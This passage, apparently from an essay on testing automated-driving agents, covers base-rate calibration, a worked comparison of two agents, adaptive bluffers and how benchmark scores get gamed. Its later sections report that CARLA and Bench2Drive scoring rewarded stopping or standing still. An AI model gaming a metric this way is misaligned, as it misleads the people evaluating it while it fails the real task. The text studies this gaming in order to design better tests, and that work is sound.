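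The test can misjudge an agent's calibration because half of its scenes are emergencies, while on a real road very few may be. Suppose one case in 50 on the road is a real emergency, and a cue is 20 times as likely in a real emergency as otherwise. The cue then raises the odds of an emergency from 1:49 to 20:49 on the road, a probability of 0.29, and from 1:1 to 20:1 in the test, a probability of 0.95. An agent that answers 0.29 is right for the road but looks far too hesitant in the test. The tester can correct this by counting each scene without an emergency 49 times.

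Many driving systems output only a path, without probabilities, so the tester can score only their behaviour. A vision-language model can also give a reason, but Liu, Yan and colleagues found that a model can choose a good action but explain it badly, so it makes sense to score the explanation and the action separately.

### Two agents compared

Suppose the test has 100 scenes with a real emergency and 100 without. Agent A makes way in 95 of the real emergencies and 40 of the other scenes. Agent B makes way in 80 of the real emergencies and 5 of the other scenes. An agent loses 10 points each time it fails to make way in a real emergency and 1 point each time it makes way when there is none. The table also includes an agent that always makes way and one that never does.

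| | Agent A | Agent B | Always makes way | Never makes way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 100 real emergencies | 5 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| False, out of 100 other cases | 40 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss over the 200 scenes | 90 | 205 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loss per 1,000 cases if one in 50 is real | 402 | 89 | 980 | 200 |

In the test itself, A loses 5 × 10 + 40 = 90 points and B loses 20 × 10 + 5 = 205. A therefore looks more than twice as good as B, but it barely beats an agent that makes way for everyone.

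If only one case in 50 is real, 1,000 cases include 20 emergencies. A misses one of them and wrongly makes way in 40% of the other 980 cases, so it loses 10 + 392 = 402 points. B misses four and wrongly makes way in 49 cases, so it loses 40 + 49 = 89 points. B is now much better, and A does worse than an agent that never makes way, which would lose 200 points.

The ranking changes when about 19% of cases are real. It also depends on how harmful each kind of error is, but with one real case in 50, a missed accommodation would have to be about 114 times as harmful as a false one before A became the better choice.

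The calculation assumes that the agents behave on the road as they do in the test, which may be unfair to A. The test scenes without an emergency are deliberate lookalikes. Ordinary impatient drivers are usually easier to recognise, so A's rate of false accommodation on the road could be well below 40%. The tester therefore needs to know how common both lookalikes and emergencies are, and traffic recordings could supply rough figures.

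A hundred scenes of each kind are also too few for a precise answer. With 5 false accommodations in 100 scenes, B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Over 980 cases, that means a penalty of anywhere from roughly 20 to 110 points. Since non-emergencies are so much more common on the road, a tester who can run more scenes should make most of the extra ones non-emergencies.

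### Unfamiliar signals, local customs and lies

An agent that has practised on horn and hazard lights may do well because it has memorised them, so some scenes should use signals that the developer has not seen in advance, such as a passenger waving a handkerchief or a driver holding a handwritten sign against the window. If the agent cannot interpret a signal but slows down, leaves room and keeps watching, it should receive credit for responding sensibly.

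Customs differ between countries too. Flashing headlights may mean "you go first" in one country and "I'm coming through" in another. The tester can run the same scene equally often in both kinds of country, so that an agent that treats every flash as an invitation fails half the runs. Formal rules also change, as Spain's did in 2026, so a pass should apply only to the region and version of the rules tested.

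Any published list of scenes will leave something out. DGITM (2025), a French transport ministry document on test scenarios for automated vehicles, discusses the risks of a finite list and recommends describing scenarios broadly and including vulnerable people and crowded situations, not only collisions between two vehicles. Researchers at Virginia Tech have catalogued interactions with emergency responders. Their catalogue is a good source of scenes, but to turn it into a test, somebody has to decide what the agent should do in each scene and how serious each mistake would be.

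Deception needs separate test scenarios, because a liar chooses the cues that work. The tester can start with bluffers who copy the father's horn and lights, then let them adapt. If they discover that the agent always gives way after ten seconds of hooting, they will hoot for ten seconds. A useful measure is the average time bluffers gain after, say, 100 attempts, compared with the average time gained by drivers with a real emergency. The tester has to report both figures together, because an agent can easily reduce the first by ignoring everybody.

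The same approach works for software agents and takes less work, because it doesn't require simulating a car. An urgent request to delete files because a disk is full can have the same wording whether it is honest, mistaken or a trick. The test should measure whether the agent checks the disk's records before doing something irreversible, and whether it still acts in time when the disk really is full. A test in which every urgent request is a trick would reward an agent that refuses them all.

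### Gaming the test

Developers will optimise for whatever the test measures, sometimes without meaning to cheat. Under the CARLA Leaderboard's old scoring formula, each new fault cut the score by the same proportion, so competitors could score higher by stopping the car early than by finishing the route. The Leaderboard changed the formula for this reason.

Under the new formula, each further fault lowers the score by a smaller proportion, but this does not completely remove the incentive to stop early. A car that has completed 80% of its route without a fault has 80 points. If it expects to hit one vehicle before the finish, completing the route would lower its score to 100/1.7, or about 59.

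Bench2Drive's comfort score has a similar flaw. It divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts how many are smooth, so time spent standing still counts as smooth driving. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that across eight systems, the score correlated almost perfectly with time spent standing still (r = 0.97). When they measured comfort by distance travelled, the correlation fell to 0.06.

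Standing still is an especially easy shortcut in a test of emergency behaviour, because it avoids most collisions and can look like caution. In the paired scenes, the delay score should detect it, provided that an agent loses more points for blocking the father than for being slow on an empty road. The tester should also publish results for four very simple agents: one that always makes way, one that never does, one that stops at anything unusual, and one that ignores its sensors. If any of them scores close to the best entry, the scoring needs to change.

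Keeping some test scenes secret and replacing them regularly makes them harder to memorise. The most convincing check is whether the agent also improves outside the simulator. Fire departments log the vehicles that get in their way. If an updated agent blocks half as many ambulances in the test as its predecessor did, the departments' complaints per mile driven should also fall over the following months. If they do not, the update has raised the agent's test score without improving its driving.
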